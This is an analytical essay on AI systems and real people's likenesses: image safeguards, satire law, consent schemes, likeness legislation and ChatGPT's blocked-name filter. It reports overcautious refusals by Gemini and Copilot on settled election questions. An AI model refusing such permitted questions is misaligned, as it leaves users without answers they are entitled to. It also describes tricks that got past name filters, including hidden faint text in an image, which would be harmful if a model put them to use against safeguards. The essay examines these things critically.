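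A more useful approach is to consider what would happen if the claim were false. A user who falsely claims to be the senator and wants help drafting a speech about road repairs will do no great harm, so the model can help without verifying the claim. A false claim attached to a request for a sexual image could do lasting harm, so the model should refuse, even though it would also be refusing the real senator. It doesn't matter whether the claim is true for the arrest photograph, because the picture would deceive the public and the senator can't consent on the public's behalf. A similar claim would do little to justify a request for the nurse's address, since the real nurse would already know it.

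Claims about purpose are harder to deal with. Suppose request 5 left out the plan to post the picture as real, and the user said it was a prop for a television drama. That could well be true, but the model can't check, and a convincing forgery could do serious damage. The model could offer a realistic picture of an invented senator being arrested, which would suit most dramas without helping most forgers. A film-maker whose story is about the real senator would lose out, and would have no way to prove an honest purpose.

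### How OpenAI checks images

OpenAI has to make these decisions very quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools. That is about 6,600 a second. If the company's checks were wrong about one image in ten thousand, it would make 400,000 mistakes a week.

OpenAI's earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, were separate models. The company's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) explains that the 2025 image generator was part of the model inside ChatGPT. The chat model's refusals were the first safeguard, and separate checks covered the prompt and the finished picture.

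Later versions moved further towards judging what the user intends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes safety classifiers that check the text of a request before anything is drawn. A safety model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies then inspects all the text and images that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. In OpenAI's tests, the checks on prompts and on images each caught some violations that the other missed.

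By September, when Images 2.5 came out, OpenAI described the opening check as a language model evaluating the request against policy. It said the safety reasoning model was trained to reason about both policy and the intent behind a prompt. The software may have changed less than the new wording suggests, since the company says both versions rest on the same foundations.

Images 2.5 also analyses an uploaded picture together with its instruction. Suppose a user uploads an ordinary press photograph of Senator Whitlock and types "put her in handcuffs, with two police officers". The photograph is harmless, and the instruction names no one and could describe a scene from a crime novel, but the combination is suspicious. A name list would find nothing to block, and a classifier that examined the photograph and the text separately might pass both.

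The 2.0 version's "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before it draws, was also trained by OpenAI to avoid a refusal by turning a harmful request into a safe one. It produced violating pictures much less often than the standard mode, even before the final checks. The prompt rewriting that Greene and colleagues recorded in 2024 was cruder because it just removed the politician. A model that understood the purpose of a request could keep the senator and change the style.

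OpenAI has also changed how it measures success. It now tries to assess how likely pictures are to cause real harm, instead of matching them against a list of forbidden categories. A checker that matched categories might flag any picture of a politician in handcuffs, while one that assessed likely harm could allow a newspaper-style cartoon of the scene. The company has since published a system card for Images 2.6, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists as covering its safeguards and safety evaluations.

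### Whether models can make these judgments

All of this depends on models answering the six questions well, and there is less evidence that they can than the policies suggest. Pham and colleagues found that even identifying the person is uncertain when the name is unusual.

OpenAI's recent image tests can't settle the question of satire. For Images 2.5, OpenAI grouped religious satire, "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious figures and attempts to trick the system into a category called "other", and reported only one set of results for the whole category. OpenAI also wrote every prompt in the test to produce a forbidden image, so a system that refused all satire would score very well. The company measured over-refusal for the 4o image generator in 2025, but the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report it. The Chinese standard's bank of questions that a model should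 answer would be a useful addition.

In 2024, Nandy and colleagues tested whether models that handle both pictures and text could spot and explain irony. Their dataset, YesBut, had 2,547 images, of which 1,084 were satirical. The models did poorly without special training, which suggests that a model can recognise everything in a picture and still miss the joke. But newer models are much more capable, and the pictures mostly poked fun at everyday life, so the result is weak evidence of how today's systems would handle a cartoon of a senator.

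Telling public people from private ones is harder to test because the right answer changes with the topic and the date. The nurse becomes a public figure on hospital staffing when her campaign begins, and a model trained before then won't know about it unless it searches for news. A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat someone as public in every respect because there is a lot about them online. A good test would ask about the same person in two roles, as OpenAI's example of the Toronto mayor does, and would include people who recently entered public life.

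### When officials and judges disagree about satire

Sceptics can reasonably ask why anyone should expect software to recognise satire when officials and judges argue about it for years. *Kohls v. Bonta* illustrates the difficulty. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

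One of the laws, AB 2839, allowed lawsuits over materially deceptive election content. It exempted parody only if the work carried a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any other text on the screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He found that a disclaimer of that size would fill the entire screen in a video like Kohls's and obscure the message. He struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He also ruled against the companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. He found that it conflicted with the federal law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts.

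The case is better evidence of disagreement between a governor and a judge than of disagreement among judges. The dispute was mainly about what the state may demand of a parody, and much less about whether the video was one. An older Texas case, *New Times v. Isaacks*, fits the objection better. In 1999 a Dallas newspaper published an invented story in which a judge jailed a six-year-old girl over a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The story named a real judge and a real district attorney, who sued for libel. Two courts refused to dismiss the case, but in 2004 the Texas Supreme Court reversed them, holding that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the story as fact.

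These disputes are about hard cases, and most requests are easier. A court would have no trouble with a drawing of a senator as a snail, for example. A list of blocked names doesn't avoid the problem of hard cases, because it blocks all satire of the people on it, whether the case is doubtful or clear. Unlike a court, a model can also propose changes before the work exists. It might offer to draw the scene as a cartoon or to put a joke newspaper's name in the corner. The ruling on California's disclaimer is a reason to offer such changes rather than require them, since a clumsy label can ruin a joke.

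Musk's repost is more troubling for contextual judgment. Kohls's own followers could see the word "parody", but people who came across the video on Musk's account had to work out for themselves that it was one. A model that approves a realistic picture because the user promises to label it as a joke is relying on a label that the next person can crop out. OpenAI adds provenance data and an invisible watermark to pictures from Images 2.5. Both can help someone who checks the file, but someone scrolling past on a phone won't notice either. The model should therefore judge how an audience will take a picture mainly by what is visible in it. Under that rule the snail would pass easily, but the model would sometimes refuse realistic satire that American law protects.

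## The case for letting the person depicted decide

The company sets the rules whether a name list or a model applies them. Many performers and privacy advocates think the company shouldn't make the final decision, because a person's likeness belongs to that person. They care about whether Senator Whitlock agreed to the picture, and a model can't determine that by analyzing the prompt more closely.

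A product can follow this principle by requiring opt-in consent or by keeping an opt-out list. The choice mainly affects people who do nothing, often because they have never heard of the product.

Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 700 would dislike appearing in strangers' AI pictures and 300 wouldn't mind. If 50 of the 700 find the opt-out form, the system can still depict the other 650 against their wishes. If the product requires opt-in consent and 60 of the 300 enrol, nobody appears unwillingly, but users can't depict 240 people who wouldn't have minded. These numbers are invented, but an opt-out list will always leave people who don't know about it unprotected, and requiring opt-in consent will stop users from making some harmless pictures. A company that needs plenty of faces to make its product fun has a reason to prefer the opt-out.

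### Performers, privacy advocates and critics

An actor's likeness is also a source of income. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a Hollywood talent agency, wants companies to get "clear, documented consent" before using anyone's name, face or voice, as Ray reported in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (2026). It also wants artists to be able to set limits, monitor how people use their likeness and stop false endorsements, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. Such an arrangement is closer to a licence than to a simple yes or no. A singer might allow comedy sketches but forbid advertisements, and a plain list of names cannot record those terms.

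The actors' and broadcasters' union SAG-AFTRA has pressed for a federal law on the subject. Its open letter drew more than 16,000 signatures, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

Privacy advocates worry more about people who have no agent and nothing to sell. Thorin Klosowski, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Washington Examiner that AI generation is a new use of photographs people have been posting for years (*Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026). Someone who shared holiday pictures in 2015 for people to look at could hardly have agreed to let strangers put her in new scenes.

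The EFF also opposes the federal likeness bill that SAG-AFTRA supports. The two positions are compatible. An Instagram setting restricts what one company's tool does with a user's photographs, and everyone can still criticise that user by other means. A legal right over realistic depictions would apply wherever the picture appeared, and powerful people could use it against their critics. In June 2026, the EFF and other civil society groups warned senators of a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes lawful speech can silence it by complaining.

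### OpenAI's opt-out list

OpenAI chose the opt-out when it began allowing pictures of public figures in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang argued more broadly against blanket refusals and defended the opt-out list as a way to treat everyone equally, whatever their status.

The offer was open to anyone OpenAI's models could depict, and who that includes depends partly on what the user supplies. If a user types only a name, a model can draw the person only if its training data included enough labelled pictures of them. It may well be able to draw Senator Whitlock from a name alone, but it can't draw the nurse unless the user uploads a photograph of her. One reader asked Jang, under her post, what she thought about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

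Although the list formally treats everyone the same, it favours people with staff. The senator's press office will hear about it and can fill in a form, but the nurse would have to learn that it exists and guess that someone might upload her picture. Jang's post also leaves out practical details, such as how people prove who they are and what the software does with an entry.

### Sora 2 and Martin Luther King Jr.

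Six months later OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for video. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, which generates video with sound, and an app for sharing the results. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a ban on making videos of public figures from text prompts and on showing any real person who hadn't consented through a feature called "cameo". Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* explains that users enrolled by filming themselves from several angles and recording their voice. They could then decide whether other people could make videos of them.

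Cameos avoid the namesake problem. When a user selects a particular person's cameo, the software doesn't have to work out which Dana Whitlock the user means. But it still has to recognize people who haven't opted in to keep them out of videos. OpenAI restricted uploads of videos and of images showing realistic people. After outside testers attacked the system, the company also adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifiers, so its opt-in system still relied partly on lists.

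OpenAI tested the safeguards with thousands of prompts written to defeat them. For sexual content using someone's likeness, the system blocked 98.4 per cent of the unsafe material (an underblocking rate of 1.6 per cent) and let 97.6 per cent of the harmless material through (an overblocking rate of 2.4 per cent). The other published categories cover subjects such as violence, self-harm and political persuasion. None measures how often Sora 2 depicted a living person who hadn't consented, although the consent requirement was the main rule for real people.

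Consent also protects only the person who gives it, and viewers can still be misled. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let people use his likeness, and one resulting video showed police confronting him over a hit-and-run that never happened, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. Paul evidently didn't mind, but a viewer who took the video for news would have believed something false about him.

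The rule didn't protect the dead. Users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. They also made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, and King's daughter Bernice both asked people to stop sending them videos of their fathers.

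On 16 October 2025 OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking depictions of him. OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but accepted that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. It said that authorised representatives and estates could ask it to exclude someone. The app therefore needed living people to opt in, but could depict the dead unless their heirs opted out. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it wasn't immediately clear who would count as a historical figure or whether families would have to apply case by case.

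Bernice King argued that her father was never an elected official, that his image isn't in the public domain and that many of the videos were "foolishness" that didn't count as free speech. Her point about elected office has some merit, because voters need to be able to ridicule the people who govern them. But Jerry Falwell held no office either, and the Supreme Court protected a foolish parody of him. Her case is stronger against realistic videos of invented crimes, which viewers could believe, than against obvious cartoons, but a block on someone's likeness stops both.

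Hollywood objected to Sora 2 as well. CAA and another large agency, United Talent Agency, opted their clients out within two weeks of the launch. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in the first days that depictions would require rights holders to opt in, instead of being allowed by default.

Sora closed before anyone could see how well these arrangements worked over time. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to how much computing power Sora used. The app and website shut down on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the version outside developers could build on.

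In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a plan to bring Sora back. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, writes that OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a startup founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox finance chief. The startup would make it a professional film-making tool, but the two sides hadn't agreed on terms. People who recorded cameos agreed to appear in OpenAI's app, so a new operator that took consent seriously would have to ask them again.

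### Muse Image

Meta went back to the opt-out with Muse Image, an image generator it released on 7 July 2026. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a new picture, and Meta didn't notify the person. People who wanted to prevent this had to change a setting under "Sharing and reuse" in the Instagram app, but changing it didn't remove pictures already made.

In some respects this was the best-designed opt-out of the three cases. A tag points to one account, so a user who tagged the nurse would not get the senator. People who objected were already logged in, so Meta had little identity checking to do, and they could opt out by changing a single setting. But the setting did nothing for people without an Instagram account, or for friends and children who appeared in someone else's public photographs.

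Critics objected mainly to the feature being on by default. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Klosowski and CAA said it should be opt-in, and SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Meta replied that it had built in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections address harmful pictures, but these critics also objected to harmless ones made without asking the person shown.

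Meta switched the tagging feature off three days after launch, as Moon reported in *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (2026). The quick reversal is good evidence that the default was unpopular with organised critics. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary Instagram users thought, since they had hardly had time to find out about the feature.

### The name list underneath

Unless an account identifies the person, as in Instagram's case, an opt-out list is a list of names supplied by the people depicted, and the company has to keep it accurate.

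The company must first verify the identity of the person who objects. Anyone could write in claiming to be Dana Whitlock and ask it to stop drawing the senator, so it needs an identity document or something equally reliable. If an agent or an estate writes, the company needs proof that they may act for the person. Heirs may disagree, and a living client may change agencies. A talent agency can handle this paperwork for hundreds of people at once, while the nurse would have to repeat it for every image generator she could find.

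A nurse and a senator who share a name have an equal right to object. If the nurse opts out and the company stores only her name, she also unintentionally blocks pictures of the senator. The company could record her job and home town and use entity linking to tell the two apart, but prompts that don't indicate which woman is meant would cause the same problem as any other name list.

Matching names doesn't catch request 8, in which the user describes the senator by her job and haircut, or an uploaded photograph that has no caption. To catch those, the company has to store reference pictures of everyone on the list and compare them with the faces in uploads and finished images. People who don't want AI companies to use their faces would therefore have to give those companies good pictures of themselves.

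Face matching also becomes less accurate as the list grows. As long as errors are rare, the chance that an innocent face triggers a false match is roughly

false matches per face ≈ entries on the list × error rate per comparison

If a matcher makes one false match in every 10 million comparisons, a list of 10,000 people would lead it to wrongly block about one in 1,000 faces of people not on it, and a list of a million would raise that to nearly one in ten. These figures are invented too. A company could require a closer resemblance before blocking a picture, but it would then miss more of the people who had objected. The matcher would have particular trouble with cartoons, because a snail with the senator's hair and glasses has few of the measurements that software takes from a photograph.

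### If the senator opts out

An opt-out list blocks none of the eight requests until Senator Whitlock objects. Once she opts out, it has the same effect as a company's own name list applied only to images. It blocks the snail cartoon, the fake arrest that names her, and the sexual image. If the company also matches faces, it can block request 8 too.

A cartoonist who is blocked from depicting a senator is no better off because the senator requested the block herself, and may be worse off. A company that blocks names before an election can lift the block afterwards, while a politician has little reason to withdraw an objection. Opt-in consent blocks the cartoon from the first day, since a senator who dislikes it will never consent to it.

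The cartoon is also the picture for which her consent should matter least, because it comments on how she does her job and nobody will take it for fact. If office-holders could veto such pictures, those with the most to hide would probably be the first to do so. Falwell, for example, would surely have vetoed the parody advertisement that the Supreme Court protected.

A company could limit what an objection covers. The senator might be able to block realistic pictures, sexual images and advertisements, but not obvious caricature of her public conduct. The nurse, who holds no office, could block everything. This seems the most defensible version of an opt-out list, and it would allow the snail. But someone would have to decide what counts as caricature and who holds public office, and OpenAI had hoped to avoid those decisions by letting people choose for themselves.

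### What the law requires

US federal law already lets people object to sexual images of themselves. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without the consent of the person shown. It covers AI-generated images, such as the ones xAI's chatbot Grok made of real people, if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell them from real photographs. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

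The Act has no specific exception for satire. Its criminal ban on images of adults exempts matters of public concern, which gives journalists some protection, but the removal rule has no such exemption. The Act doesn't cover the snail cartoon because it is neither sexual nor realistic. The Act is aimed at publishing and hosting, so it doesn't determine which requests an AI company should refuse. Request 6 would fall under the criminal ban once the user posted a convincing image.

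Denmark's government proposed a much broader right in 2025. Its draft amendment to the copyright law would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, sexual or not, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously harm someone's rights or interests. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. Any version that parliament adopts may differ from the draft.

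The closest American equivalent is the NO FAKES bill, which would give everyone a federal intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. Its sponsors introduced the latest version in May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts it as the fourth in about three years. The bill would prohibit distributing unauthorised digital replicas and offering products "primarily designed" to make them. A general-purpose image generator might fall outside the second rule, since most of its pictures show no real person. Platforms would have to remove replicas after a complaint, and people who thought a removal was mistaken could file a counter-notice.

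The right wouldn't always stay with the person depicted. Like a 2024 Tennessee law, the bill includes a provision that protects record labels that have contracts with artists. Dead people would get only partial protection. A committee amendment sets out how to register rights for people who died in the ten years before the law takes effect, which would exclude both King and Robin Williams. The same amendment limits liability when a replica happens to resemble someone who isn't famous.

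The bill exempts "bona fide" news and uses "consistent with the public interest" in genuine commentary, criticism, satire or parody (Cato Institute, 2026). Earlier versions covered only highly realistic replicas. If that limit remains, a snail cartoon wouldn't need an exception, but a realistic parody such as Christopher Kohls's imitation of Kamala Harris would. The free-speech group FIRE objects that the news exception applies only when the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it.

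A platform would have to apply these exceptions before any court did. It could owe up to $750,000 for each work if it failed to make a good-faith effort to remove unauthorised replicas, and the EFF says the bill does not protect a platform that misjudges whether something is satire. If a platform receives a complaint about a parody video and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that leaving it up would bring the maximum penalty, the expected cost is $750, far more than one video usually earns. NetChoice, a technology industry group, says the bill would lead platforms to remove lawful content for this reason. YouTube and TikTok still support the bill, though they would have to make many of these decisions.

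The Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "digital fingerprint" as an identifier for one piece of material, reliable enough that software won't confuse it with another. A platform could use a fingerprint to automatically block reposts of a video it had already removed, but not to find a new video of the same person or tell whether the new one was a joke.

The committee approved the NO FAKES bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. One of them, Ted Cruz, blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had sponsored the Take It Down Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* recounts that a single senator, Cory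 Booker, blocked an early attempt to pass it. With NO FAKES stalled, control over a likeness in non-sexual pictures still depends largely on state law. In California, heirs hold the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, while other states set different terms.

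## Harmless requests that name filters refuse

Blocking a name does little harm if the name is rare and hardly anyone has a reason to mention it. The harm grows with the number of people who share the name, while the block usually benefits only one of them. Suppose a chatbot blocks the name of a senator, Dana Whitlock, to protect her. If 500 users share her name, and each one's full name comes up in 20 conversations a year, in cover letters, emails and invoices, the block would break 10,000 harmless conversations a year, in addition to any about the senator. These numbers are invented, but the names that ChatGPT was found to be blocking in late 2024 ranged from very rare to fairly common.

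### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't finish an answer containing the name David Mayer. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it would begin to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then erase its text and display an error message. Within days, people had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

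Tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* showed that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended it.

Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, asked ChatGPT who had founded the university's Berkman Klein Center, which he co-founded. ChatGPT named two of his colleagues but not him, and broke off when he pressed it. In an article reprinted in the center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), he suggests that OpenAI had added a separate filter at the last step. ChatGPT worked normally if he included his middle initial or had it use the word "banana" in place of his name. Otherwise, it sometimes stopped just before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it. This variation would fit a filter that runs alongside the answer so that other users don't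 have to wait for the check.

The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models, or in the Playground, its test site for developers, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The simplest explanation is that the filter was in the ChatGPT app rather than the model. If so, it did not stop the same model from producing false stories about these people in other companies' products.

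### What is known about each name

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The company told Zittrain, who directs a Harvard data project that OpenAI helps to support, that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. It had written the filter as a patch in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, and had hardly changed it since. It would not discuss any individual case except his.

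| Name | Person probably meant | Documented | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | He complained about a false bribery story, and says OpenAI then made ChatGPT return an error | That his was the first name on the list |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | He wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a harassment claim against him | That OpenAI blocked his name for this reason |
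| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | OpenAI told him that a spot check had turned up fabrications | Nothing |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data-protection regulator | He publicised his requests that ChatGPT stop using his data | That the block was OpenAI's response |
| David Faber | CNBC presenter | Nothing | That he had made a privacy request |
| David Mayer | Unclear | OpenAI called the block a mistake | That a historian or a Rothschild heir was behind it |

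Techdirt objected that Ars Technica presented the reasons as known in its headline, when its article only speculated, as everyone else had. OpenAI's later answer to Zittrain supports Ars Technica's general explanation but confirms the reason for only one of the six names. Suing OpenAI was not enough to get a name blocked, since ChatGPT handled Mark Walters's name normally when Ars Technica tried it during his defamation suit against the company. Being cited in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI was not enough either. Turley and Zittrain had both written work cited there, but 404 Media got no errors when it tried other cited writers.

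### How Hood's complaint ended

Hood's case most clearly links a complaint to a block, though accounts conflict on how it ended. ChatGPT had told users that he spent 30 months in jail for bribing foreign officials, when he had actually exposed the bribery at a company owned by Australia's central bank. He was threatening to sue by April 2023, when Fortune (2023) covered the story.

Panichi (2024) reported in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* that OpenAI had "quietly settled" a lawsuit. Hood's lawyer confirmed that the company had agreed to remove the false content. But Hood told the Sydney Morning Herald, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, "I did not launch court action." In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, he says OpenAI ignored his lawyers' first letter, then replied aggressively and took no responsibility.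 He says he gave up because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Derek Wilding, a media law specialist in Sydney, notes in *Test case tanks* that Hood would also have struggled to prove that enough people had read the false answers to justify large damages.

These accounts are consistent if Hood threatened to sue, OpenAI removed the false story from ChatGPT, and he then dropped the claim. There was no court case to settle, and none of the accounts mentions a payment. Hood also says that OpenAI corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when someone asked about his past. His statement is the best evidence that OpenAI used a block as a remedy.

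### The wrong David Mayer

The Mayer block attracted the most guesses because so many people have the name. Users of conspiracy forums settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that antisemitic conspiracy theories have targeted for generations. He told the Guardian that he had not requested the block, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild." A clear message about why the chat had stopped might have prevented much of this speculation.

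A more likely candidate is David Mayer, a theatre historian at the University of Manchester. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) recounts that he faced restrictions on his travel and communications because a Chechen militant on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias. Mayer died in 2023, more than a year before anyone publicised the ChatGPT block. Nobody has shown that he or his family asked OpenAI for anything, and the company declined to say whether the error was related to a deletion request. Even if OpenAI never had him in mind, its filter hid his work because it matched a name without checking whose it was, as officials had done when they mistook him for a terrorist.

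OpenAI lifted the Mayer block by 3 December 2024. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names were still blocked. Turley wrote two weeks later that ChatGPT still wouldn't produce Mayer's name, but a reader replied with a full biography of the historian that ChatGPT had just written. Zittrain's name was still blocked in mid-December, when OpenAI told him that a more refined tool was on its to-do list.

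### What the blocks cost

People who share a blocked name lose the most because the product fails them at ordinary tasks. As Ars Technica points out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A user called David Mayer would have had trouble getting help with a CV or an email signature. A filter that masks names would have returned the text with a gap, but ChatGPT's filter ended the conversation.

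Sharing a name can also harm people when there is no filter. An aerospace expert named Jeffrey Battle sued after a chatbot attributed to him the crimes of a convicted terrorist with the same name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) mentions the case. Blocking "Jeffrey Battle" would have stopped the false accusation but also hidden both men. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that developers need ways to make shared names unique. Entity linking would do this, which would help people named David Mayer, whose name the filter blocked, as well as the two men the chatbot confused.

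A blocked name can also break a task for a user who has never heard of the person. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and an ordinary user would not have known why. The owner of a website could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page. A request to summarise a long report could also fail by accident if one of the six names appeared in a footnote.

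Users had good reason to ask about most of the people missing from ChatGPT's answers. Scorza served on the Italian authority that forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023. Zittrain writes about how to control AI. Turley, who comments on law for Fox News, had publicly criticised ChatGPT for inventing a sexual harassment claim set on a student trip that never took place, and for citing a nonexistent newspaper article. There is no evidence that OpenAI wanted to silence any of them, and Turley doubts that it was retaliating. But a company that blocks the names of people who complain will tend to remove its critics from its product, even if it doesn't intend to.

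Scorza's case differs from the others if, as seems likely, he got roughly what he asked for, and he may well prefer the block. It still hinders voters and journalists with questions about a public regulator, as well as anyone else named Guido Scorza, though that name is surely much rarer than David Mayer.

### Two privacy complaints against OpenAI

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another way to object to false answers. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections and deletions. The Viennese privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the GDPR, and the central issue in both is whether hiding a name is enough.

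In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date but could block certain prompts, such as ones containing the person's name. That would also suppress everything else about the person.

The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public profile, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, so a neighbour might have believed it. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might remain inside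 the model, and that hiding it from users did not meet the company's duty to keep data accurate.

OpenAI has a reasonable technical point, since a language model holds no single record that an engineer could correct. Search engines have an easier task because every page has an address. Binns and Edwards describe a 2009 English case in which the judge accepted that Google could block a particular page but had no simple way to keep offending words out of its results permanently. They still think the rights to correction and deletion may offer more meaningful protection than libel law, but they warn that researchers are still working out whether developers can comply.

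ChatGPT's blocked names support noyb's narrower point that hiding a name doesn't correct a falsehood. Adding a middle initial was enough to get past the filter, and the API had no filter. Even a perfect filter would only have replaced the false story that Hood had gone to jail with an error message, which wouldn't have told people who had already read the story that it was false.

Blocking one claim about a person without blocking the person's name is difficult because a claim can be worded in many ways. A rule against "Brian Hood" near the word "jail" would stop some versions of the false story, but it would miss "Hood served 30 months" and would also stop a sentence saying that Hood exposed people who risked jail. OpenAI could instead use a safety classifier that follows written instructions, such as to stop any answer claiming that Hood took part in the bribery and allow answers explaining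 that he reported it. The classifier is slower than a string match, so OpenAI could use a string match to find the few answers that mention Hood and run the classifier only on those.

A tool like that would seem to avoid the choice OpenAI described in 2024 between a wrong birthday and no information at all. But it would only hide the wrong date, and the complainant had asked OpenAI to correct or erase it.

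### Politicians and elections

Google and Microsoft blocked whole subjects as well as people. In late 2023 Google announced limits on the election questions its chatbot would answer, and during 2024 the chatbot, by then called Gemini, sent many users to Google Search instead. Wired reported in June 2024 that neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would answer when asked who had won the 2020 American presidential election. ChatGPT and several other chatbots answered correctly. Refusing this question was a clear case of overblocking, because the answer is settled and has no plausible harmful use.

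AI Forensics, a European non-profit group that investigates algorithms, measured these refusals in 2024. Gemini refused 98 per cent of the group's election prompts, and Copilot refused about half of the same sample. Copilot refused 90 per cent of questions about the European Parliament elections when they were asked in English, but only 28 per cent when they were asked in German. Gemini's API lacked the safeguards on its website, much as OpenAI's API lacked ChatGPT's name filter.

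Some of these refusals may have been right, since the companies had reason for caution. In 2023, AI Forensics and the group AlgorithmWatch had found factual errors in about a third of the answers that Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, gave about elections in Switzerland and two German states. A voter who gets the wrong polling date may miss the vote, while being sent to a search page by Gemini takes only a few seconds. A refusal with a useful link therefore inconveniences users much less than ChatGPT's refusals, which didn't direct them to another source.

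Caution is a weaker reason to refuse election questions once the vote is over. In March 2025, four months after the American election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many questions about elections and political figures, and sometimes wouldn't name the sitting president. A chatbot with a rule like that would refuse to summarize Senator Whitlock's votes, which is the most useful of the eight requests and the easiest to check. Google and Microsoft have replaced their models since then, so these results are poor evidence of how often either chatbot refuses such questions in 2026.

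### The case for a crude block

Hood's experience is also the best argument for ChatGPT's filter. The false story about him mixed correct names, dates and places with a prison sentence he never served, and he thought many users took ChatGPT's answers "as gospel". He couldn't afford a trial. Libel law also focuses on damages, as Binns and Edwards point out, and does little to prevent further false answers. A block was the quickest remedy OpenAI had. Hood said the changes limited the harm to his reputation.

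Zittrain, whose own name was filtered, thinks a coarse filter is the only way to be sure of removing a particular word, because a small change in a prompt can produce a completely different answer. But the filter blocked only one spelling of his name, so the model could still discuss him if a user included his middle initial. Binns and Edwards also expect name filters to fail.

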